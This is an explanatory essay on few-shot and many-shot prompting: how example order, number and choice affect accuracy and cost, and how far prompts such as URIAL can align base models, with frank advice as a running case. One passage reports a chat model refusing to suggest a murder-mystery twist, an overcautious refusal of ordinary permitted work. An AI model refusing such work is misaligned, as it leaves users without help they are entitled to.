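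A typical order already achieves most of the best order's accuracy, so the 98% makes the benefit of choosing an order look larger than it is. Averaged over the 12 models and three classification tasks for which the team gives full results, accuracy was 54.2% for an average order, 58.8% for the chosen one and 59.8% for the best. The gain of 4.6 points is worthwhile but very uneven. Llama 3.1 8B nearly doubled its score on the encyclopedia entries, from 32.6% to 63.7%, while the 7-billion-parameter Gemma did slightly worse on them with the chosen order than with an average one.

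Good orders did not carry over to other tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, nine models averaged 43.9% with the best order for that dataset and 40.0% with an average order. With an order borrowed from MATH, a harder set of problems, they again averaged 40.0%. On MATH, an order borrowed from GSM8K scored 14.5%, against 14.8% for an average one. This isn't very surprising, because the team transferred a rule about alphabetical positions, such as putting the fifth example first, and there is little reason for such a rule to suit different problems.

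Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, made the search more efficient by learning which examples should come early. Each example i has a score θᵢ. To draw an order, the software fills the positions one at a time, choosing example i from those left with probability

exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ),

where j runs over the examples not yet placed. It tests a batch of such orders on labelled data, keeps the best fifth, raises the scores of the examples that tend to come early in them, and repeats. On five classification tasks with four examples, this added between two and three points for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Trying the same number of random orders did almost as well, since four examples have only 24. With 16 examples the learned scores had a clearer advantage, of nearly two points over random trying. Batorski and Swoboda acknowledge that their method requires labelled data and a separate search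 for each task.

Lu and colleagues had tried to do without labels. They had the model itself write new film reviews, discarded whatever labels it attached, and ran every order on the invented reviews. They then scored each order by the entropy of its answers,

−Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ,

where pᵥ is the share of reviews that received label v. With logarithms to base 2, an order that splits the reviews evenly between two labels scores 1, and an order that calls 95% of them positive scores about 0.29. Keeping the four orders with the highest scores weeds out those that make the model give nearly always the same answer. Across 11 tasks, this improved accuracy by 13% in relative terms. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 rose from 66.8% to 81.8% on film reviews, while the largest GPT-3 stayed at 93.9%.

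This method seems to have less to fix in newer models. In Batorski and Swoboda's tests with four examples, it added one point for Llama 3.1 8B and nothing for Qwen2.5 7B. Possibly these models seldom get stuck on one label.

### Ordering examples of frank advice

None of these searches transfers easily to the prompt for frank advice. Trying all 24 orders on 250 requests would produce 6,000 replies, and someone would have to judge them. A difference of two percentage points between two orders would amount to five replies out of 250. Judges of frankness will disagree about far more than five, so the winning order might have won only by luck or because it suited those judges. Using another model as the judge would be cheaper, but it would replace the operator's standard of frankness with that model's.

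Calibration and most ways of scoring orders also need a fixed list of answers, as Saglam and Kalogerias note. Someone could invent two labels, "frank" and "gentle", and have a second model sort the replies. But orders that produce equal numbers of frank and gentle replies would then get the best entropy scores, and calibration would treat an even split as the neutral starting point. An even split is a sensible target for film reviews when half of them are positive, but the operator of an assistant is still trying to decide how often it should be blunt.

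Saglam and Kalogerias offer a score that works on free text. It starts from the probabilities that the model assigns to the replies already in the prompt, each given the text before it. For a reply of n tokens, the confidence is

c = exp((1/n) Σₜ log pₜ),

where pₜ is the probability of its t-th token. They use a score built from such values to adjust the numerical form in which the prompt enters the model, and the order of the examples stays fixed. An operator could in principle compare orders by the same score. However, it measures how predictable the example replies are to the model, and a reply can be predictable without being good advice. Their tests used copying and rule-learning tasks with exact answers.

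It is unclear how much order matters for this kind of prompt. Xiang and colleagues studied only tasks with definite answers and left open-ended writing for later work, and Li, Wang and colleagues did not test dialogue. All four replies in the frank prompt take the same line, so a recency bias would not tilt the model towards a different verdict, though the model might still pick up incidental features of the last reply, such as the café reply's use of figures. Order seems more likely to matter in a prompt that pairs opposite verdicts. If the pregnancy that should stay secret comes first and the overdose that should be disclosed comes last, a recency bias would make the model more likely to recommend telling the family in its next answer. Reversing the order would make it more likely to recommend silence.

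An operator can check whether order matters by running the same requests through several orders of the examples and comparing the replies. This doesn't require knowing which replies are right, though finding the best order does. If the advice about a family secret changes when the two examples swap places, the prompt hasn't settled the question, whichever answer is correct. The same check works for moral questions with fixed options, where a program can count the changes.

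## How many examples fit in a prompt, and do more help?

The context window puts an upper limit on the number of examples. If W is the size of the window in tokens, R is the room kept free for instructions, the conversation and the model's reply, and t is the average length of an example, then the number of examples K can be at most

(W − R) / t.

GPT-3 has a context window of 2,048 tokens. If about 550 are kept free for conversation, enough for about 400 words, 1,500 remain for examples. Current windows are hundreds of times larger. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Anthropic lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table below allows 900,000 tokens for examples in GPT-6 Astra.

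| Kind of example | Tokens each | Fit in GPT-3 | Fit in GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking question with its category | 27 | 54 | 32,800 |
| Chat with a summary | 168 | 8 | 5,360 |
| Conversation from the 2021 assistant prompt | about 430 | 3 | 2,100 |
| Geometry problem with a worked solution | about 820 | 1 | 1,100 |
| Ten-page story with a frank reply | about 4,000 | 0 | 225 |

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) reports measured lengths for the banking questions and the chats. The geometry length is based on an estimate in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that a geometry example can be about 30 times as long as a banking one. The other lengths are rough conversions from word counts.

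Context window size used to severely limit the number of examples. The 14 conversations that Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021 would have needed three times GPT-3's window. GPT-6 Astra could hold about 2,100 conversations of that length, or all 10,003 training examples for the banking task (roughly 274,000 tokens). Long documents can still fill the window. If the frank assistant reviewed 90,000-word novels, only seven examples would fit.

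The amount of text that fits in a given number of tokens also varies by model. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens as about 750,000 words for Claude Opus 4.6 but 555,000 for Opus 4.7, which divides text into tokens differently.

### What a long prompt costs

The model processes each token in a prompt using all the earlier ones, so a prompt of n tokens involves n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the computation for these pairs.

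Caching avoids most of the repeated work of processing the examples. Later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the model's internal results for the examples stay the same whatever the user asks, and the software can compute them once and store them. This works only if the examples come first and never change. The model must still use all the stored results to process each new token, which Bertsch and colleagues note takes a lot of computation.

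Caching makes long prompts much cheaper to reuse. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, or $0.40 per million when they come from the cache, according to OpenAI's November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*. Storing tokens under the 12-hour option costs $20 per million. Suppose an operator uses 200,000 tokens of examples, about 465 conversations like those of 2021. Without a cache, the examples add $1.60 to every request. With one, the operator pays $4.00 once and then 8 cents per request, or about $84 for 1,000 requests instead of $1,600. A 400-token prompt would cost $3.20 for the same 1,000 requests without a cache.

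Some developers charge more for very long prompts. According to its *GPT-6 Astra* page, OpenAI doubles the input and cache rates for the whole request when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. At those rates, 900,000 tokens of examples cost $18 per request, or $1.80 from the cache. Anthropic also charged double for long prompts in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 now processes up to one million tokens*. It has since switched to one rate for the full window, according to its *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. On Opus 4.6, the same examples cost $4.50, or $0.45 at Anthropic's listed cache rate.

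Similarity search benefits little from a cache because it puts different examples before each request. It can still be cheaper because it needs fewer examples. Ten freshly chosen conversations of 430 tokens each would cost about 3 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's full price, less than reading 200,000 tokens from the cache.

A model may also use a long prompt poorly even when everything fits. The benchmark GraphWalks tests whether a model can trace connections through a long list of links that fills the prompt. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reports a score of 96.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 71.8% for GPT-6 Astra. So a window of a million tokens doesn't guarantee that a model can use all of it reliably. But tracing links is hard in itself and isn't much like imitating examples, so these scores don't measure how many examples a model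 can use well.

### Hundreds and thousands of examples

Longer context windows led to research on many-shot prompts, which contain dozens to thousands of examples. According to *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Agarwal and colleagues (*Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, 2024) and Bertsch and colleagues achieved results competitive with fine-tuning.

Bertsch and colleagues tested mostly 7-billion-parameter models on five classification tasks and one summarisation task. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised classification accuracy by 36.8 points on average for a version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token window. On tasks with many categories, accuracy often kept rising past 2,000 examples. Summaries, which take up more space, improved up to at least 250 examples.

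The team's best results with randomly chosen examples show how much the original window of about 4,000 tokens had held Llama 2 back:

| Task | Categories | 4,000-token window | 80,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, coarse types | 6 | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Questions, fine types | 50 | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| Requests to a home assistant | 68 | 76.9% | 87.5% |
| Banking questions | 77 | 56.4% | 88.1% |
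| Requests on many subjects | 151 | 60.9% | 89.3% |

The gains were smallest with six categories and largest with 77 and 151. The short window holds about 180 requests from the last task, barely more than one per category, so many of the extra examples probably helped by covering categories that the model had hardly seen. (Some of the improvement may also come from the extra training that adapted the model to long text.)

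Stronger models needed fewer examples. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples of the task with 151 categories. Accuracy rose at first but soon levelled off, and part of the rise came from the models giving fewer answers that weren't on the list of categories. Frank advice has no such list to learn, so extra examples might stop helping sooner. In tests of general assistant quality, gains levelled off after about 10 to 30 examples.

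Results with images were more favourable to long prompts. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 14 datasets, including medical and satellite images. Prompts with up to almost 2,000 examples beat prompts with fewer than 100 on every dataset. On many of them, Gemini's performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. That means going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples helps about as much as going from 10 to 20, but adds a hundred times as many tokens.

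In Bertsch and colleagues' tests, the choice and order of examples also mattered less when there were more of them. On banking questions, picking examples by the words they shared with the query beat random picking by 51.5 points with one example, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. But grouping 1,169 examples by category lowered accuracy by 25.7 points. An operator with hundreds of examples of frank advice would therefore do better to mix the subjects than to put all the examples about budgets together.

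In a further experiment, Bertsch and colleagues restricted attention so that each example could draw only on others nearby, while the query could still draw on all of them. Accuracy stayed nearly the same. This suggests that the model mostly finds relevant examples when it reaches the query, and gains little from combining thousands of them into a general rule. If that holds for moral cases, a long list of precedents would help with requests that resemble one of them, but much less with a new kind of dilemma.

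Fine-tuning on the same data was not clearly better than prompting. With few examples, prompting usually beat a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on most datasets, but only with far more examples than would fit in the context window. It also makes each later request cheaper, because the examples are no longer in the prompt. Fine-tuning is no longer an option for some customers, since OpenAI's documentation lists it as unsupported for GPT-6 Astra and its price list describes the service as closed to new users.

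### Examples with worked reasoning

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* repeated these tests with examples that include a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out between the question and the answer. The reasoning tasks were maths problems and questions about detective novels, and the other tasks were mainly classification. It used at most 128 examples because worked solutions are long.

Classification improved steadily as the number of examples grew. On the reasoning tasks, models without special training in reasoning, even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, had unstable results and often got worse. Reasoning models improved. Qwen3 14B solved 66.2% of geometry problems with 16 examples and 73.1% with 128, and its reasoning became 24% shorter. With thinking mode off, it solved 65.8% with the same 128 examples. DeepSeek-R1 also improved as examples were added, although DeepSeek warns against using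 them. This result is compatible with the warning, since improving from a few examples to many doesn't establish that many are better than none.

GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, scored 76.0% in geometry with 16 examples and 75.8% with 128. On the detective novels, its score rose from 80.5% to 85.7%.

Similar examples helped with banking questions, but on the reasoning tasks the most similar examples did worse than the least similar. One query was about a right-angled triangle with a line drawn from the right angle to the longest side. The retrieved example also involved right-angled triangles, but its solution relied on 60-degree angles and was useless for the query.

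To test whether models use the worked steps, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* kept every question and answer but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one. This made almost no difference with 16 examples, but with 128 it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for Qwen3 8B and 2.5 for Qwen3 14B. The paper treats this as evidence that models absorb procedures from the examples. But Qwen3 8B still rose from 57.6% to 65.8% with the mismatched solutions, which is most of its gain with the correct ones. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something else.

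Order became a bigger problem on reasoning tasks. The study put the same examples in five random orders and measured the standard deviation of accuracy. It stayed low for classification but grew with the number of examples for reasoning. A repeat with new examples gave a less regular picture, in percentage points:

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
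| Qwen3 8B, number theory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, geometry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

Only Qwen2.5 14B shows a steady increase in order sensitivity, and Qwen3 14B shows none. With five orders tested, the estimate of the spread is also uncertain by about a third. It seems safe to conclude that adding worked examples doesn't eliminate order sensitivity the way adding examples largely did in classification, but the claim that sensitivity reliably grows is weaker.

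The proposed explanation is that reasoning examples work like a course of lessons, in which abrupt changes of subject do harm. To measure this, an encoder turns each example i into a vector eᵢ, and the ordered examples form a path through the space of vectors. The turn at example i is the angle

θᵢ = arccos[(eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁)·(eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (‖eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁‖ ‖eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ‖)],

which is 0 degrees when the path continues straight and 180 when it doubles back. Across random orders, more turning went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.55. An ordering method that keeps neighbouring examples close and the turns small beat the original order in 18 of 24 comparisons. GPT-5.2's geometry score rose from 75.4% to 80.8% with 64 examples, but by only 0.2 points with 128.

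This method needs no answer key, unlike a search for the most accurate order. An operator could apply it to examples of frank advice without having anyone judge thousands of replies, but it is unknown whether it would improve the advice.

### Which kind of task does moral judgment resemble?

Neither Bertsch and colleagues nor *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* tested a moral task, so we can only infer from other tasks whether more examples help with moral ones. On the surface, advice about a family secret looks like classification with two categories, keeping the secret and telling someone. If an obvious feature, such as danger to someone's life, settles the choice, more examples should make it more likely that one closely matches the request, and their order should matter less.

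The pregnancy and overdose cases seem more like the geometry problems, where the nearest example can suggest the wrong approach. Many moral questions also require weighing several facts against each other, which takes more than following a single precedent. So tone and bluntness probably behave more like classification tasks, and hard dilemmas more like reasoning tasks.

The form of the examples may matter too. Examples that give only a verdict are short, so hundreds would fit easily. Adding the reasons for each verdict would make the examples longer and more like those whose order still mattered at 128. An operator who wants to include reasons should repeat the order check after enlarging the prompt, because advice that is stable with 16 examples may not be stable with 128.

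### The supply of good examples

Longer context windows have removed the space limit for most short examples, and caching has made large prompts affordable for many uses. But models still don't use every example well, and people still have to supply the examples. Filling GPT-6 Astra's window would take about 2,100 conversations like the 14 from 2021, and people who agree on 14 answers may well disagree on some of 2,100. Knowing how many examples fit also doesn't establish how many it would take to convey a value.

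A model could write the examples itself. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, models generally did better with solutions they had written than with the dataset's solutions, sometimes even when their own had wrong answers. With 16 geometry examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.6% using its own incorrect solutions and 23.6% using the dataset's correct ones, probably because a model finds text in its own style easier to use. For moral advice, though, examples that a model writes unaided will tend to express the judgments it already makes. If the operator wants different judgments, someone still has to check and correct the examples.

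## Can a few examples turn a base model into a good assistant?

A base model needs little training to start behaving like an assistant. In the 2023 LIMA project, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 examples, and it compared well with assistants that had received far more training. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pre-training, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a prompt might convey the style just as well without any fine-tuning.

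### What fine-tuning changes

Lin and colleagues tested the hypothesis by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions, one token at a time:

1. The tuned model answers a request, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position in that answer, the base model receives the request and the answer so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The software checks how highly the base model ranked the token that the tuned model chose.

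In answers to 1,000 requests, Llama 2 7B and its chat version ranked the same next token first at 77.7% of positions. At 92.2% of positions, the chat model's top token was among the base model's top three. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or belonged to warnings and refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about chihuahuas, the base model also ranked first nearly all the tokens that gave the breed's name, weight and length. The two models differed most at the start of an answer.

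Lin and colleagues took this as strong support for the hypothesis, but the support is weaker for questions of conduct. The base model never had to write an answer alone, because at every position it had the chat model's text to continue. A few tokens can also decide a reply. If someone wants help hurting a friend, whether the answer begins with "Sorry" or "Sure" may determine whether the model refuses or helps, which is more than a superficial difference.

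Evidence also suggests that fine-tuning adds more than style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave a base model only the part of alignment that the paper classes as superficial. The model improved but still did worse than the fully aligned version, particularly on school maths and on questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods.

### Retrieved examples

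Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, turned a base model into an assistant by using similarity search to find examples for each prompt. To create the examples, he took 9,716 requests from an open-source collection and had ChatGPT answer each one. About nine examples fit in the 3,000 tokens he allowed for each prompt, and he put the closest match last.

GPT-4 then compared the answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model won 11.4% of the comparisons without examples, 62.9% with random examples and 78.4% with retrieved ones. Meta's chat version of the same model, which Han estimates was trained on roughly three million items, won 84.1%. Nine examples therefore closed most of the gap, and even random ones closed much of it.

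The examples worked less well on a request that raised a question about how an assistant should behave. Han asked for a brutal "roast" with swearing and sampled several answers. Both the model and its 70-billion-parameter version sometimes politely declined and sometimes insulted the user. Of the five closest examples, two were requests that ChatGPT had refused, one for a dirty joke and one for instructions on cursing someone, and three were harmless requests with ordinary answers. Han suspects that this mixture produced the inconsistency and that a larger, finer-grained collection might fix it. But people could also disagree about whether an assistant should insult someone who asks for it, and a larger collection would help only if its answers handled such requests consistently.

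### How a URIAL prompt works

Lin and colleagues used the same few examples for every request and put their effort into the writing. They called the method URIAL, for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment". The default prompt has 1,011 tokens, arranged as follows:

1. An opening line introduces a list of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and headings mark each query and answer.
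2. A short list of rules describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest. It asks for detailed, well-structured answers in an engaging tone, forbids harmful or unethical content even where it might be helpful, and allows the assistant to decline controversial topics.
3. Three examples follow. In one, a person asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The assistant sympathises, declines, and suggests talking to someone trusted or reporting the theft. Another covers lawful ways for a detective to obtain a confession, and the last lists types of renewable energy.
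4. The user's request comes under a new query heading, followed by an empty answer heading for the model to continue from.

Every sample answer opens with a greeting, and the longer ones use numbered lists. Lin and colleagues copied this style from ChatGPT and similar assistants because they thought people had rewarded it during those assistants' training.

They tested the method on 1,000 requests, 200 of which were designed to draw out harmful content. OpenAI's models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

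| Model and method | Average | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no examples | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 7B, plain examples | 3.18 | 1.97 |
| Llama 2 7B, retrieved examples | 3.72 | 2.17 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B, URIAL | 4.63 | 4.92 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned version | 4.44 | 4.75 |
| Llama 2 70B, URIAL | 4.74 | 4.96 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 4.67 | 5.00 |

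With the two stronger base models, the prompt slightly outperformed the official training and avoided some of its side effects. The 70-billion-parameter chat model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, apparently to avoid anything harmful, while Lin and colleagues found the prompted base model more balanced. Using three different examples barely changed Mistral's average score. With eight examples, Llama 2 7B's safety score rose to 4.97, but its other scores fell a little. Lin and colleagues still did not recommend replacing training everywhere, and they expected coding, mathematics and interactive agents to keep needing it.

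URIAL differs from the plain examples in its style, rules and sample refusal, so the table can't show which of these made the difference. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the parts of the prompt in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, using Llama 2 models of three sizes. Examples mattered most. The worst result for a 7-billion-parameter model with examples (4.19) was higher than the best for a 70-billion-parameter model without them (3.81). The rules mattered mainly for safety. When the prompt had examples but no headings, adding the rules raised the smallest model's safety score from 4.17 to 5.00 but lowered its helpfulness from 4.36 to 4.25. The largest model showed no such trade-off.

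### A harder test

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran URIAL on more models and a harder benchmark. (They are a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who studied calibration.) MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. Some of the results, which include scores from URIAL's own published records, were:

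| Base model | Average, URIAL | Average, tuned version | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.11 | 7.20 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.13 | 8.00 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.40 | 8.74 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.71 | 8.52 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompt beat the tuned version on the opening question for only two of the nine models tested, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1. Lin and colleagues had used both in their original tests. On follow-up questions, the tuned version always won, usually by a wide margin.

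The gap between tuned and prompted models widened with a better base model. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the tuned average rose from 7.20 to 8.74 while the prompted average fell from 7.11 to 6.40. Developers' training methods had presumably improved, while the prompt stayed the same. The examples may also have suited Llama 3 less well, because Lin and colleagues wrote them for older models. For Llama 3 70B, the gap was about 3.5 points in coding, mathematics and extracting information from text, but only 1.7 points in writing, which is closer to what the examples demonstrate.

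The settings used to generate text explain part of URIAL's original success. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and used a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. With those settings and no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on opening questions, against 7.00 with URIAL. With more random sampling, the base model without examples did much worse, while the tuned version scored about the same under every setting. So one benefit of tuning is that good answers don't depend on careful settings.

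But examples can also help when the settings stay the same. Zhao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Under the same settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 won only 2.9% of comparisons with no examples and 12.5% with three random examples from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 detailed answers generated with GPT-4 Turbo.

Adding URIAL's rules made no significant difference to Mistral's MT-Bench scores, whichever of the three examples were in the prompt. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding about safety, because MT-Bench doesn't measure safety. The rules that Zhao and colleagues print also differ from Lin and colleagues' version. Zhao and colleagues' rules ask for thorough, well-structured answers and don't mention ethics, so the result provides little evidence about ethical rules.

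### Pairing questions with the right answers

Min and colleagues had found that random labels in the examples do little harm in classification, and suspected that correct answers might matter little in free-form writing too. Zhao and colleagues tested this by tampering with the examples in several ways. They used URIAL's three examples, and then six, adding three that had done well in a search. The scores on opening questions were:

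| What the prompt contained | Llama 3.1 8B, 3 examples | Llama 3.1 8B, 6 examples | Mistral 7B v0.2, 6 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.52 |
| Questions only | 4.48 | 5.10 | 5.53 |
| Answers only | 6.83 | 6.98 | 7.02 |
| Answers moved along by one question | 5.69 | 2.13 | 5.59 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.26 | 5.49 | 4.63 |
| Random answers from other categories | 3.73 | 4.36 | 1.50 |
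| Correct pairs | 6.95 | 7.81 | 7.43 |

With three examples, answers alone worked almost as well as complete question-answer pairs, which fits the idea that a short prompt mostly conveys style. But mismatched pairs were usually worse than no examples. When each of six questions was paired with the answer to a neighbouring question, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13, close to the minimum of 1. The prompt still contained all the correct answers, so the wrong pairing caused the drop.

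The score for moved answers may be low because, unlike random answers, they follow a rule. Each one belongs to the neighbouring question, and a model that picked up that rule would stop answering the question it was given. This is only a guess, since Mistral was less affected. Whatever the explanation, Min and colleagues' result doesn't carry over to open-ended answers, where a mistake in assembling a prompt could do real damage.

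### More examples, or the same examples as training data

URIAL uses only a few examples. Zhao and colleagues tested larger numbers, drawing up to 50 random SkillMix examples for Mistral 7B v0.2 and up to 250 for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on opening questions rose at first, then levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, and Llama's declined slightly beyond 100. Scores on follow-up questions fell as the prompt grew, eventually below those of the base model with no prompt.

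Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding many. The team tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept the one with the best MT-Bench score. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on opening questions from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more rounds raised it to 7.81. However, the search used the same 80 questions as the final test, with a different judge. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B won 8.2% of comparisons with the resulting six examples, 7.3% with URIAL alone, and 11.6% with three random SkillMix examples. Some of the MT-Bench gain was therefore probably specific to that benchmark.

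Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the two models on examples from the same collection. This allows a much fairer comparison than using the official chat models, whose developers had far more data. On opening questions, the two methods were about equal for Mistral up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best result from prompting with 20 to 30. Someone who had a few dozen good examples and only needed answers to opening questions would have had little reason to fine-tune Llama.

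Fine-tuning did better than prompting on follow-up questions at every size. Zhao and colleagues suggest that prompts did badly because their examples contained no follow-ups, so the model kept answering in the style of an opening reply. That is probably part of the reason, but the fine-tuning data had no follow-ups either, and training on it improved the follow-up scores. A model seems to follow the exact form of examples more closely when they are in its prompt than when it is trained on them.

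Two-turn examples recovered some of the loss. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up to each URIAL example, Llama 3.1 8B's score on follow-up questions rose from 5.31 to 6.44. It reached 6.71 when they instead left the URIAL examples unchanged and added three two-turn SkillMix examples under a separate label, which closed a little over half of the gap to the tuned version's 7.73. Mistral's score also rose, from 5.55 to 6.31 at best. Using six extra two-turn examples instead of three didn't improve either model's score further.

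The examples made models that already had assistant training perform worse. Adding URIAL to the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B v0.2 lowered its score on opening questions from 7.92 to 7.58, and on follow-ups from 7.18 to 6.48. An operator might still want to use examples to change such a model's behavior, but should check whether they also make its ordinary answers worse.

Huang and colleagues found a similar division with Llama 2. With a prompt, the 70-billion-parameter base model beat the chat version on factual questions and on using software tools. It lost on MT-Bench and on IF-Eval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as a required length. On IF-Eval it scored at most 33.9%, compared with 45.5% for the chat version and 30.9% for the base model without examples. The smaller models followed these instructions better without examples.

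### How examples shape the start of an answer

Examples seem to do most of their work in the first few words. Zhao and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of next-token probabilities P and Q:

D = Σᵥ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v)),

where v runs over all possible tokens. It equals 0 when the two sets are identical. The team fed the same 25 sample answers to a base model with and without the URIAL prompt. The probabilities differed a lot for the first few tokens and then became almost identical. Fine-tuning on as few as three examples changed the probabilities throughout the answer.

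Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, built a method on this pattern. The model writes its first ten tokens with the examples in the prompt. The software then removes the examples and lets the model finish, while reinserting some of the internal activity it recorded where the request ends and the answer begins. On one benchmark, Llama 2 7B's answers beat GPT-4's 21.6% of the time with this method and 15.0% of the time with the examples kept throughout. The chat version of Llama 2 7B beat GPT-4 17.5% of the time. The method was about five times as fast as keeping the examples.

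The method often failed on lists, because each new item is partly a fresh start without the examples to guide it. It also didn't make Llama 2 7B safe. The model scored 2.09 out of 5 for safety, compared with 5.00 for the chat version. Mistral 7B scored 4.34 with the same method, so the result depends heavily on the base model.

This would both help and hurt the prompt that asks for frank advice. Each sample reply opens with a verdict, such as "Not yet" or "I wouldn't sign". If examples mainly shape the opening, the model should pick up this bluntness easily and use its own knowledge to supply the reasons. But when a story is ready for the competition, a model that has already written "Not yet" will probably find faults in it anyway. The experiments didn't test frankness, so this is an inference from how the examples affected other answers.

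### Newer base models and the limits of the benchmarks

These comparisons used models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. More recent work suggests that tuning still helps models use examples, at least in classification. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on sorting banking questions into categories, and the tuned model did much better. The base model was close to chance with one to five examples but improved when the number per category rose from 50 to 70. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen all beat their base versions when given 32 retrieved examples.

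Base models have also changed. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compared sample answers from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 base models. Qwen3's answers were organised and informative, while Llama 3 often repeated itself or echoed the prompt. Qwen3 might therefore need less help from examples, though the comparison was informal and the paper's method does not use examples to steer the model.

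A good result with a recent base model would also be harder to interpret. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that newer base models, such as Llama and Mistral, may have trained on text written by other language models. A model trained on many chatbot conversations may need little prompting to imitate a chatbot. A prompt could then work very well partly because the model had, in effect, already received some assistant training.

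Even if a prompt matched training on all these benchmarks, that would mainly show that it produces helpful conversation. Zhao and colleagues studied how well models follow instructions, and mention safety-oriented tasks as possible future work. The safety scores in the other studies come largely from requests that a decent assistant should clearly refuse, such as the request to torture a friend. A model could refuse all of those and still give poor advice to someone whose sister wants them to keep a secret.

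## What do examples leave undecided about a value?

A few examples show a model how to act in a few cases, and the model has to extrapolate to all the others. The four replies in the frank-advice prompt fit rule A, "be frank always", and rule B, "be frank when the person can still act on it", equally well, because the story, the lease, the budget and the cover letter could all still change. The rules lead to different replies when someone shares the same short story the day after the competition closed and asks what the assistant thinks. Under rule A, the assistant says that the first two pages should have been cut, while under rule B it is gentler because the criticism comes too late to help.

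The four replies also fit other rules. All are discouraging, so a habitual fault-finder would write the same things. None concerns health or family, so the replies also fit a rule of being blunt about paperwork and tactful about people.

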